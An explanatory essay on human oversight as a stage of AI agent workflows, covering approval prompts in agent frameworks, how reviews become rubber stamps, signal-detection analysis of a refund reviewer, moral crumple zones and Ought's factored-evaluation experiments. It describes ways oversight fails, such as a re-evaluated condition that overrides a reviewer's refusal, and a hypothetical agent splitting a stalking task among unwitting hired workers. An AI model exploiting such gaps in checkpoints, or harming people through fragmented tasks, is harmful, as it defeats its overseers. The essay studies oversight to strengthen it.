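# Human oversight as one stage of an AI agent workflow

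## How a person becomes one stage of an agent workflow

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a database, sending a message or paying a bill. It works in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Businesses often divide a job among several agents and reserve one step for a person, who approves an action, checks a result or supplies something the software lacks. Developers call this a "human in the loop".

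A job of this kind is a *workflow*, a set of linked steps in which the output of one step is the input of the next. Each step is a *stage*, which a model, an ordinary program or a person can carry out. A *reviewer* is a person who approves, rejects or corrects what other stages produced. Governments have begun to expect workflows to include a reviewer. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that Singapore's framework for agents, for instance, calls on organisations to set checkpoints that require human approval. How much protection a checkpoint gives depends on whether the reviewer exercises judgment or simply approves whatever arrives.

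Suppose an online shop handles refunds with four agents and one employee, the reviewer. The first agent summarises customers' complaints, the second looks up the orders, and the third proposes a refund. The reviewer approves or refuses it, and the fourth agent pays the refunds she approves. She has not spoken to the customer or seen the goods, and she knows only what the software shows her about the case.

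### Workflows of people, then of models

People filled stages like hers long before language models did. On crowdsourcing platforms, requesters post small paid tasks for large numbers of online workers. A single worker's answer to a big task was often poor, and small changes to the instructions changed the answers. So researchers cut big jobs into *microtasks*, small pieces that a person can do without seeing the whole job, and joined them into workflows with built-in checks. Soylent, a system for editing text, became a standard example. To shorten a document, some workers found passages that could be cut, others rewrote them, and another group verified the rewrites, acting as reviewers in the sense above.

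Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), in *AI Chains*, applied the idea to language models and named crowdsourcing's pipelines and microtasks as their inspiration. They define chaining as breaking a complex task into smaller steps that independent runs of a model can each complete, and using the output of one or more steps as input for the next. In their example, a model rewrites blunt feedback that a talk had too many words on its slides, a meandering argument and no contact with the audience. When a single run had to make the feedback friendlier, add suggestions and cover every problem, the model wrote a bland paragraph that missed several of the requirements. A three-step chain that listed the problems, produced suggestions for each and then composed the paragraph did better. In a study with 20 participants, who used the same model with and without chaining, the chained version gave the better result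 about 82% of the time.

Part of that gain may have come from the interface, which showed participants the entire chain and let them rewrite the instructions for any step, edit what passed between steps, or rearrange the steps. The shop's employee handles only one step and cannot see the others.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) later made a larger comparison of the two traditions in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*. They searched the literature in August 2023, found 313 candidate papers on crowd workflows and 180 on chaining, and kept 107, of which 68 were on crowds and 39 on chains. With few exceptions, a paper qualified only if it involved at least two steps, with one worker's output informing another's input, so asking ten people the same question and taking the majority answer did not count.

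They describe all these systems with three building blocks:

- **Actors** do the work. They are crowdworkers, language models or the user who wants the result.
- **Subtasks** are what the actors do: generate, evaluate, improve, focus, partition and merge.
- **Architectures** connect the subtasks, and can be sequential, branching, redundant, dynamic or communicative.

In these terms the refund line is a sequential architecture with five actors, and the employee's subtask is "evaluate". The survey calls both people and models "workers", which makes sense from a designer's point of view because either can do a subtask. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list different weaknesses for each, including fatigue for crowdworkers and invented facts for models, and they note that models have trouble validating their own output. Both literatures also describe faults caused by dividing the work. An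 early error can cascade through later steps, or the assembled result can be incoherent. Dividing work also causes context loss, in which information about the goal, the history and the other steps goes missing along the way.

The survey separates the *designer*, who defines the workflow, from the *user*, who receives its output. The shop's employee is neither, which matters for how the software involves her.

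### How the agent stops and starts again

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs (refund, order 1182, $60), and ordinary software then runs the function. Agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, put a person between these two steps.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the LangChain framework pauses a run for a person's decision. When the model proposes a tool call, the framework checks it, before running anything, against the developer's policy, which names the tools that need a person's consent. If the refund tool is on the list, the framework halts the run and saves its state, so that the answer can come much later. The application then shows the employee an *approval prompt*, the message that asks a person to allow or refuse an action. She can have up to four options: approve the call as it stands, edit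 its values, reject it with feedback, or respond with a message of her own, an option meant for tools that ask a person a question. The run then resumes. An approved or edited call executes, and after a rejection the model receives a message saying so and continues from there.

OpenAI's toolkit works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending items with a state from which it can resume. The same run continues after the application approves or rejects the items. Bengio and colleagues compared the controls of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, Amazon's agent service and LangChain, and found that in all three the agent pauses before a consequential action, a person receives structured information, and the run continues only after an explicit, recorded decision.

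An explicit, recorded decision need not involve anyone's judgment, however. OpenAI states that "a person or policy" may give the approval. In its sample program, an agent cancels a customer's order. The code goes through the pending items, prints "Approval required" with the name of the tool, and approves each one on the next line. A real product would presumably ask somebody instead, but the framework would accept either. OpenAI's *Human in the loop* explains that a developer can also apply one decision to all later calls of the same tool during a run. If the shop handled a morning's complaints in a single run, approving one refund could approve all the later ones.

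A reviewer's refusal can fail because of the code around it. LangChain lets developers attach a condition to a tool so that only some calls pause for review. The framework evaluates the condition again when the run resumes, and if the result is different, it runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, "even a reject". LangChain therefore tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call, but a reviewer would have no way of knowing whether they had.

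### Who decides what the person sees

In LangChain, the developer chooses which calls pause, which of the four answers the reviewer may give, and how the prompt is worded. By default, the description begins with "Tool execution requires approval". In OpenAI's toolkit, the paused item includes details such as the agent's name, the tool's name and the values in the call.

Google's Agent Development Kit has an example similar to the refund line. In *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a finance assistant reimburses expenses, and a short function requires approval only for amounts over $1,000. In one version of the sample, the message for a larger claim includes the amount and a note that it exceeds the limit and needs a manager's approval, but not who is claiming or for what. Another sample, for time off, lets the manager reply with a number of days, and the code then takes the smaller of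 that number and the number requested. So the developer decides both what the manager is asked and which answers are possible.

Suppose a customer of the shop complains that one cup in a set of six arrived broken. The second agent retrieves the price of the whole set, the third proposes $60, and the employee sees "refund, order 1182, $60". The order exists and the amount matches it, so she sees no reason to refuse. She would have one if she read the complaint, three stages back, which says that only one cup was broken.

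None of these frameworks prevents a developer from showing her the complaint. LangChain, for example, accepts a function that generates a new description for each call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends fuller prompts. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, it lists as a common mistake showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or likely consequences, and argues that this turns review into a formality. AWS gives this as engineering advice, without measurements to support it, but the broken cup shows what the mistake would look like in practice.

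Designers also choose how far the person can intervene, and AWS built two options into Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service it launched in November 2023. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains both using the example of a staff member who asks an agent to book leave. Under *user confirmation*, the agent looks up the leave balance without approval but stops before booking, and the staff member presses Confirm or Reject. Under *return of control*, the agent prepares the booking and passes it to the application, which displays it in a form. The staff member notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, changes the date and submits the form. In the broken cup example, the employee could refuse the $60 under user confirmation or change it to $10 under return of control.

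This greater freedom also lets the staff member introduce errors that the agent won't catch. If they change three days to 100, the agent has already checked the request against the leave balance, so only the application's own validation can stop it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, AWS stopped admitting new customers to Bedrock Agents on July 30, 2026, but the successor, AgentCore, still supports return of control by pausing the run and passing the call to the developer's code.

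The leave example does not fully carry over to refunds. AWS considers the two Bedrock patterns better suited to cases where the person using the application is also the approver, and it points developers to a different mechanism where reviewers are separate people. Someone booking her own leave can check the prompt against her memory of which days she meant, but the shop's employee is deciding on a refund for a stranger's crockery and has no such memory to use.

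### Four jobs under one name

"Human in the loop" covers at least four roles, and evidence about one may not hold for another. The shop's employee is an *approver*, who decides before the money moves. An accountant who goes through last week's refunds is a *checker of finished work*. The accountant can no longer prevent a payment, but can inspect the complete result and may have more time to do it. A checker who sees the work before it is released, such as an editor reading a draft, can still hold it back.

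A *supplier of missing information* answers an agent's question and doesn't approve anything. If the second agent finds two orders under one name, it may ask the customer which one they mean, and the reply becomes input for the next step. LangChain's "respond" option is for this. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the framework treats the reply as the tool's successful result.

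*Hired hands* do work that software cannot do. The shop's agents might pay somebody nearby to visit the customer and photograph the broken cup. RentAHuman, a marketplace that two founders launched on February 1, 2026, sells this sort of help. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) documents its programming interface, which lets software search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, and book them. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, describes the rest of the process. The agent writes to a worker directly or posts a "bounty", a public offer of a task. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location. The agent checks the proof, and the platform releases the money it has been holding.

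That is the advertised arrangement, but most of the hiring seems to be done by people. Becher reports that by March 2026 more than 590,000 people had signed up for some 11,300 open tasks, and one of the founders put the number of completed jobs at upwards of 5,500. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from May 31, 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The platforms' own data labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. The labels are loose evidence, since users or platforms assign them and they cannot show who supervised a task. The listings' demands on workers are clearer, with 37% asking for photo proof and 31% for proof of identity.

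A person hired for one stage may also learn little about the whole job. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a 2026 commentary, an Iranian lawyer imagines an agent told to learn someone's daily routine. It pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and no worker could tell that together they amount to stalking. The case is hypothetical, but the platform already offers everything the agent would need.

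### Meaningful oversight and the rubber stamp

A company's claim that a human oversees its agents depends mainly on two of the four roles, the approver and the checker. *Meaningful oversight* is review by someone who can understand the case, form their own view of it and change the outcome. A *rubber stamp* is a review stage whose approvals hardly depend on whether the case is good or bad.

The first definition mostly concerns what the reviewer can see, work out and do, while the second concerns the pattern of her decisions. An employee with the full complaint on her screen, plenty of time and the power to refuse may still approve everything, perhaps out of approval fatigue, the habit of consenting to prompts after seeing too many of them. An employee who sees only an order number and an amount can refuse the absurd cases, but her approval of a refund like the one for the broken cup is bound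 to be a rubber stamp, however conscientious she is.

The number of approvals doesn't show the difference either. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed refunds are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 95. A reviewer who clicks yes every time approves 100, which looks only somewhat suspicious. A third reviewer, who refuses five at random to seem careful, also approves 95, but on average lets through 4.75 of the 5 bad ones. On a manager's dashboard, that reviewer looks the same as the perfect one. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out which refunds were wrong, then compare how often each reviewer approved those with how often they approved the rest.

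## What a reviewer needs in order to judge, and what a check can catch

Comparing a reviewer's approvals with the truth reveals how well she did last month. A shop that is still designing its review stage needs to know what would let her do well, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose an answer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

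- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation she is deciding on.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what the role is for.

A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, she knows which action to take and when, she is able to take it, and she wants to. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They use "effective" and "meaningful" interchangeably.

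### The refund approver against the four conditions

The shop's employee seems to have causal power, since the fourth agent pays only the refunds she approves. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Her refusal is a pseudo-option if the software checks its condition again when it resumes and pays anyway, as LangChain's software can. Even a control that works may offer too few choices. If the agent proposes a $60 refund, the customer is owed $10 for one broken cup, and she can only approve or refuse, she must either overpay him or pay him nothing.

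She does worse on epistemic access. She knows what the buttons do and, let's assume, what the shop's refund policy says, but she doesn't know that only one cup broke. Sterz and colleagues require sufficient knowledge, which can be far from perfect. Her prompt gives her enough information to stop a $6,000 refund on a $60 order but not to stop this one, so whether she meets the condition depends on which errors the shop expects her to catch.

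Sterz and colleagues' examples of people who fail the self-control condition include someone who is intoxicated and someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading refund prompts all day, when nearly all of them are fine, is similar. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, becomes more likely when the machine is usually right, because it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere. Improving the agent that proposes refunds could therefore make the shop's reviewer less attentive.

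An honest employee can still lack fitting intentions if her employer gives her a second goal that conflicts with the first. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must correct unfair rankings and also invite only the candidates who look best. The shop would create a similar conflict by paying its employee a bonus for clearing the queue. Sterz and colleagues also suspect that people who must file a report after each override will let some doubtful cases through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interface design. It says that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, though a more satisfying job may make good ones more likely.

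Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a factory robot and a university admissions system need different kinds of supervision. The conditions are therefore useful for finding what is wrong with a review stage, but the shop can't use them to predict how many bad refunds the stage will miss. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) instead defines effective oversight by its results, as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which takes some arithmetic to measure.

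### Signal detection and a thousand refunds

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect a faint signal in noise. In oversight, the signal is an error. Each prompt gives the employee some amount of evidence that a refund is wrong, and she refuses it when the evidence passes a threshold.

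Her *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong refunds she refuses, and her *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of good refunds she refuses. Her *unsafe approval rate*, 1 − H, is the share of wrong refunds she approves.

Langer and colleagues distinguish two things that produce these rates. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell wrong refunds from good ones. *Response bias* is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives. A reviewer who catches few errors may have trouble seeing them, or may see them and need a great deal of convincing before she refuses. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) applies to language models deciding when to act, separate the two:

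*d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

*c* = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(F)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is about 0.52 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the typical evidence from wrong refunds and the typical evidence from good ones, in units of their spread. The value of *c* is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two. A positive *c* means she leans towards approving.

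Now suppose 1,000 refunds arrive, of which 20 (2%) are wrong and 980 are good. The employee catches 70% of the wrong ones and refuses 10% of the good ones. She therefore stops 14 wrong refunds and lets 6 through. She also refuses 98 good refunds, so only 14 of her 112 refusals, or one in eight, are correct. Her *d′* is about 1.8 and her *c* about 0.4. At 30 seconds a case, the reviews take her 8.3 hours, or about 36 minutes for each wrong refund stopped.

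Most people would not guess from a 70% hit rate that seven refusals in eight are mistakes. It happens because good refunds outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the good ones is still a large pile. A manager who noticed all the angry customers might tell her to be less strict, and one who noticed the 6 bad payments might tell her to be stricter. If her sensitivity stays the same, either instruction only trades one kind of mistake for the other:

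| Her threshold for refusing | Wrong refunds stopped, of 20 | Good refunds refused, of 980 | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| As in the example | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Stricter | 18 | 294 | 6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to which of these the shop should want. In the example, the employee makes the right decision in 89.6% of cases, while a reviewer who approves all 1,000 is right in 98% and stops nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that simple accuracy measures often confuse sensitivity with bias. The shop should instead weigh the cost of each kind of mistake. The employee prevents 14 wrong payments but makes 98 wrong refusals, so even before her wages, her work saves money only if a wrong payment costs more than seven times as much as a wrong refusal. That seems doubtful for a $60 set of cups, but it might be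 obviously true for a bank transfer.

The formulas also make the idea of a rubber stamp more precise. The reviewer who refuses five refunds in every hundred at random has a hit rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so her *d′* is zero. Refusing fifty at random would make her look more vigilant, but her *d′* would still be zero.

A reviewer's threshold can also shift without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than those who worked alone, while the group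 that only got help exploring the evidence had about the same threshold as those who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no more stable. These were lay people doing word puzzles over 20 trials, so the size of the shift may not carry over to refunds. Still, a shop that tracked only accuracy couldn't detect such a shift.

### When good and bad cases look the same

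Sensitivity depends on the prompt as well as the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks error detection into three questions: whether the relevant information is available to the reviewer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Training and effort can help with noticing and interpreting, but neither helps if the information isn't there. It is possible to calculate the damage that missing information does.

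Take a group of cases whose prompts give the reviewer no way to tell them apart, and let *q* be the share that are bad. She must treat good and bad cases alike, so she approves both at the same rate, *a*. Her errors are the bad cases she approves and the good cases she refuses:

error rate = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*)

Her error rate is a weighted average of *q* and 1 − *q*, so it can't be lower than min(*q*, 1 − *q*). She reaches that minimum by approving every case if fewer than half are bad and refusing every case if more than half are. Mixing approvals and refusals does worse unless exactly half are bad. Within the group, her hit rate equals her false alarm rate, so her sensitivity is zero, however careful she is.

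Suppose the 6 wrong refunds that the employee let through were among 200 prompts, out of the 1,000, that proposed refunding the full price of a set, and that in those 6 cases only one item was broken. The 200 prompts differ only in their order numbers, which are unrelated to what broke. Here *q* is 3%, and the fewest errors anyone can make on these 200 cases is 6. To stop the 6 wrong payments, the employee would have to refuse 194 customers whose whole set was broken, which makes sense only if a wrong payment is more than 32 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Approving all 200 is probably the right policy for her, although someone who approved every prompt without reading it would make the same decisions.

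A manager who looks only at the reviewer's 70% hit rate might send her on a training course, which would not help with these 6 cases. Showing her the customer's complaint would help, because it differs between the good cases and the bad ones. Adding the agent's name, the refund tool's name, or a summary that reads "cups broken" in every case would make the prompt longer without helping her tell the cases apart. If reading a complaint takes another 30 seconds, reading all 1,000 would double her working day, but reading only the 200 that concern sets would add 1.7 hours. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the things that can help a reviewer.

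The limit applies to everything the reviewer can find out, so an employee who has the freedom and time to open the complaint herself can do better than the prompt allows. Operators in an emergency often can't investigate further. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of blame in accidents involving automation, Elish (2019) recounts the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No display in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Many alarms warned them that something was wrong, but the display did not let them distinguish the actual fault from the one they imagined.

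A reviewer who has the necessary information may still not act on it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 0% on the last ten. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so they did not have to rely on the AI, but their accuracy with its advice fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported, unprompted, that the system had deteriorated.

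Half the participants had to commit to a classification before seeing the AI's, a common remedy for automation bias. Their first answers didn't get significantly worse as the AI failed. But in the last block, after seeing its advice, this group got only 52% right, compared with 65% for those who had seen the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' self-confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt their own judgment when they should have doubted the AI. In the terms used for the refund line, they formed their own view and then gave it up. This was a laboratory study, and a real malfunction would rarely be so complete, but a subtler one would presumably be harder to notice.

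### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses one hit rate for every refund all day, although a real reviewer gets tired and some errors are much easier to see than others. It also assumes that the employee judges refunds one at a time, and it counts a wrong refund of $5 as much as one of $5,000. A second reviewer might catch some of the errors the first one missed, but not the 6 look-alikes if both see the same prompt.

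The employee's hit rate also doesn't account for what an agent may do after a refusal. If the agent proposes every refused refund once more, and she doesn't recognise it and judges it afresh, a wrong refund has a 30% chance of passing the first time, and those she stops have another 30% chance the second time. In total, 51% of wrong refunds get through, although her hit rate on any single prompt is still 70%.

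But a refusal can do more good than the calculation shows. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which developers watch for patterns over many cases and redesign the system. If the employee reports that refunds for sets are often too high, and a developer corrects the agent that proposes them, her report prevents errors that her hit rate doesn't count. A hit can also be luck, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as overseers, separately counts "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer rejects an error and names the rule it broke. The same test would work for the employee, who might refuse the $60 for a reason unrelated to the error.

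Finally, every figure above depends on somebody knowing which refunds are wrong. Langer and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but for unfair ones somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. The same problem can arise with refunds. If the shop's policy doesn't specify whether one broken cup justifies refunding the whole set, sensible people could disagree about whether to score the employee's approval of the full $60 as correct or as a miss, and the disagreement can't be resolved with a formula.

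### Who takes the blame

When one of the 6 wrong refunds comes to light, the log will show that the employee approved it. According to Sterz and colleagues' account, she was not morally responsible for it, because she lacked the knowledge to see that it was wrong. She may still be blamed, and Elish's term for this is the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

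After Three Mile Island, newspapers reported human error as the main cause. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the coverage drew attention away from the control room's designers and from managers who had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Coverage of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, was similar. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the crew, who pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes.

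Experiments lend the idea some support. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to one doing the same work with another person. Overseers may also be slow to blame the AI or its developer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a drone through ten critical situations while an AI restricted them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with a single option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with all six did.

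Elish's crumple zone needs a person and a machine that share control. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an experiment by Awad and colleagues with shared control, in which the automated driver received less blame when both drivers erred. People are often willing to blame the machine, though. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin and colleagues, 2021), 198 participants read stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash, and they blamed machine drivers more than human ones. This is weaker evidence against Elish than it looks, because each story had only one driver.

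*AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) studied people writing to each other with the help of replies suggested by an AI. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility that "would otherwise have been designated to their human partner", as Hohenstein told Inverse in *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. Someone who sends a suggested reply is in much the same position as someone who approves a proposed refund.

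Elish accepts that some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for which the press blamed the computer. She expects crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident, and notes that the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer. The experiments fit a modest version of her claim, in which a reviewer with little control can be blamed but need not be. They measure the opinions of bystanders and participants, whereas courts apply their own tests.

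An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, makes a different criticism, that Elish's idea covers only failures. The person in the crumple zone also does the unseen corrective work that prevents most failures, and the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. In the refund figures, for example, the agents proposed wrong refunds 2% of the time, but only 6 of the 888 refunds the shop paid were wrong, or 0.7%. A manager who looked only at the payments would think the agents' error rate was about a third of what it is, and might question whether the shop still needs a reviewer.

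## Experiments in which people see only part of a task

The shop's employee missed the 6 wrong refunds for sets because she couldn't see the complaint, which stayed three stages back. A business can seldom measure how much damage such context loss does, because it can't rerun a day's cases and show the employee more. Researchers can divide a task, control what each person sees, and compare the result with the judgment of somebody who saw everything. Few of their experiments involved AI agents. In some experiments, participants judged other people's work, as the employee does, but in others they produced something, such as a program or a paragraph, and what helped them may not help her.

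### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested *factored evaluation*, in which separate people each judge one part of a piece of work and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. Ought hoped that people who know nothing about a subject could one day check an expert's complex argument this way.

In each trial, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was right, or equally sure that it was wrong. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then assembled evidence for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations from it to undermine that evidence. Ought calls the result a claim tree, and prepared three versions of each:

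- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with short quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations, and judges saw one step without the others.

The judges never saw the review. At depth 2, one judge might read a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another would read the claim and its subclaims, assume the subclaims were true, and estimate how likely the claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps, about four each.

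Ought used a weakest-link rule, which counts a claim as true only if every step in its tree passes. This suits arguments, since one bad step can ruin a conclusion, but longer sound arguments are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument with four steps passes only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time.

Judges often disagreed about a step, so Ought also needed a rule for deciding whether it passed. Ought took the estimate at a set percentile of the judges' answers and passed the step if that estimate exceeded a set threshold. At depth 2 the settings were the 1st percentile and 23%, so in effect even the most sceptical judge had to think the step more than 23% likely. The researchers picked the settings separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping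 more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of a longer argument (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows cover all 51 trees that Ought built. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Judges who saw only the claim did barely better, and the quotations clearly helped. The depth-2 judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims. If approving a false claim is like approving a wrong refund, their unsafe approval rate was 4%. They also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting claims at random at that rate would have stopped about 15 of the false ones, so the judges could tell true claims from false ones to some extent, although none of them had seen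 the review.

When Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed, which is not much better than chance. The accuracy of 0.69 is therefore closer to a best case than to what new judges would likely achieve on new claims. The experts were also Ought staff, who knew the experiment's aims and had been told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees.

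The experiment also did not show that dividing an argument into more steps helps. Ought found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2, even though some depth-2 judges saw more text. Each depth-2 tree took about 32 judgments to settle one claim about a one-page review. Some of those judgments were for research purposes, but a business would spend less by having one person read the page.

### Noticing what is missing

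Ought went through the nine false claims that passed under the 25th-percentile setting and looked for reasons. In eight of them, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One of Ought's examples concerns a film that China had banned. The claim was that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had reached the world despite the ban. Four subclaims supported it:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
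2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judge had to assume that all four subclaims were true and say whether the claim followed from them. The claim does not follow. The first two subclaims establish that the film makes political statements, but not that the reviewer wanted anyone to hear them. The fourth establishes that the reviewer was pleased about the spread of the film, not of its politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

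Judges probably missed this because every idea in the claim (politics, China, the ban, the excitement) appears somewhere in the support, so checking for familiar words doesn't reveal the gap. To see it, a judge has to work out what else must be true for the claim to hold, and notice that nobody has said it. The second expert couldn't point it out because Ought's rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation from the review stated the flaw directly. Ought suggested letting rebutters make their own claims.

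Another false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentions elsewhere that one is a college graduate, but the judges couldn't know that. Ought says a claim like this looks more than 60% likely given the quotation, but is less than 10% likely given the whole review. More careful judges might have caught the mistake about China, but they needed to see more of the review to catch the one about the activists.

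The same problem could arise with the broken cup if the shop split its approval stage among several employees. Suppose one confirms that the customer paid $60 for the set of six cups, another that the customer reported a breakage, and a third that the shop refunds broken goods. All three are right, but the $60 refund is still wrong because nobody checked whether all six cups broke. The weakest-link rule wouldn't catch the error, since every link that anyone checked is sound. A fourth person would have to judge whether the three facts justify the amount, and Ought's judges often failed at this kind of question.

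### Judging a summary without reading the book

OpenAI used a similar division of labour to train a model from the GPT-3 family to summarise whole novels. The model could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, so software cut each book into about 200 passages (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

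Paid labellers trained the model by writing summaries themselves or by choosing the better of two that it had written. At every level, they judged a summary only against the text that the model had just summarised, which above the lowest level was itself a string of summaries. They could also read summaries of earlier parts of the book, but they did not need to read the book. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, which together was over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

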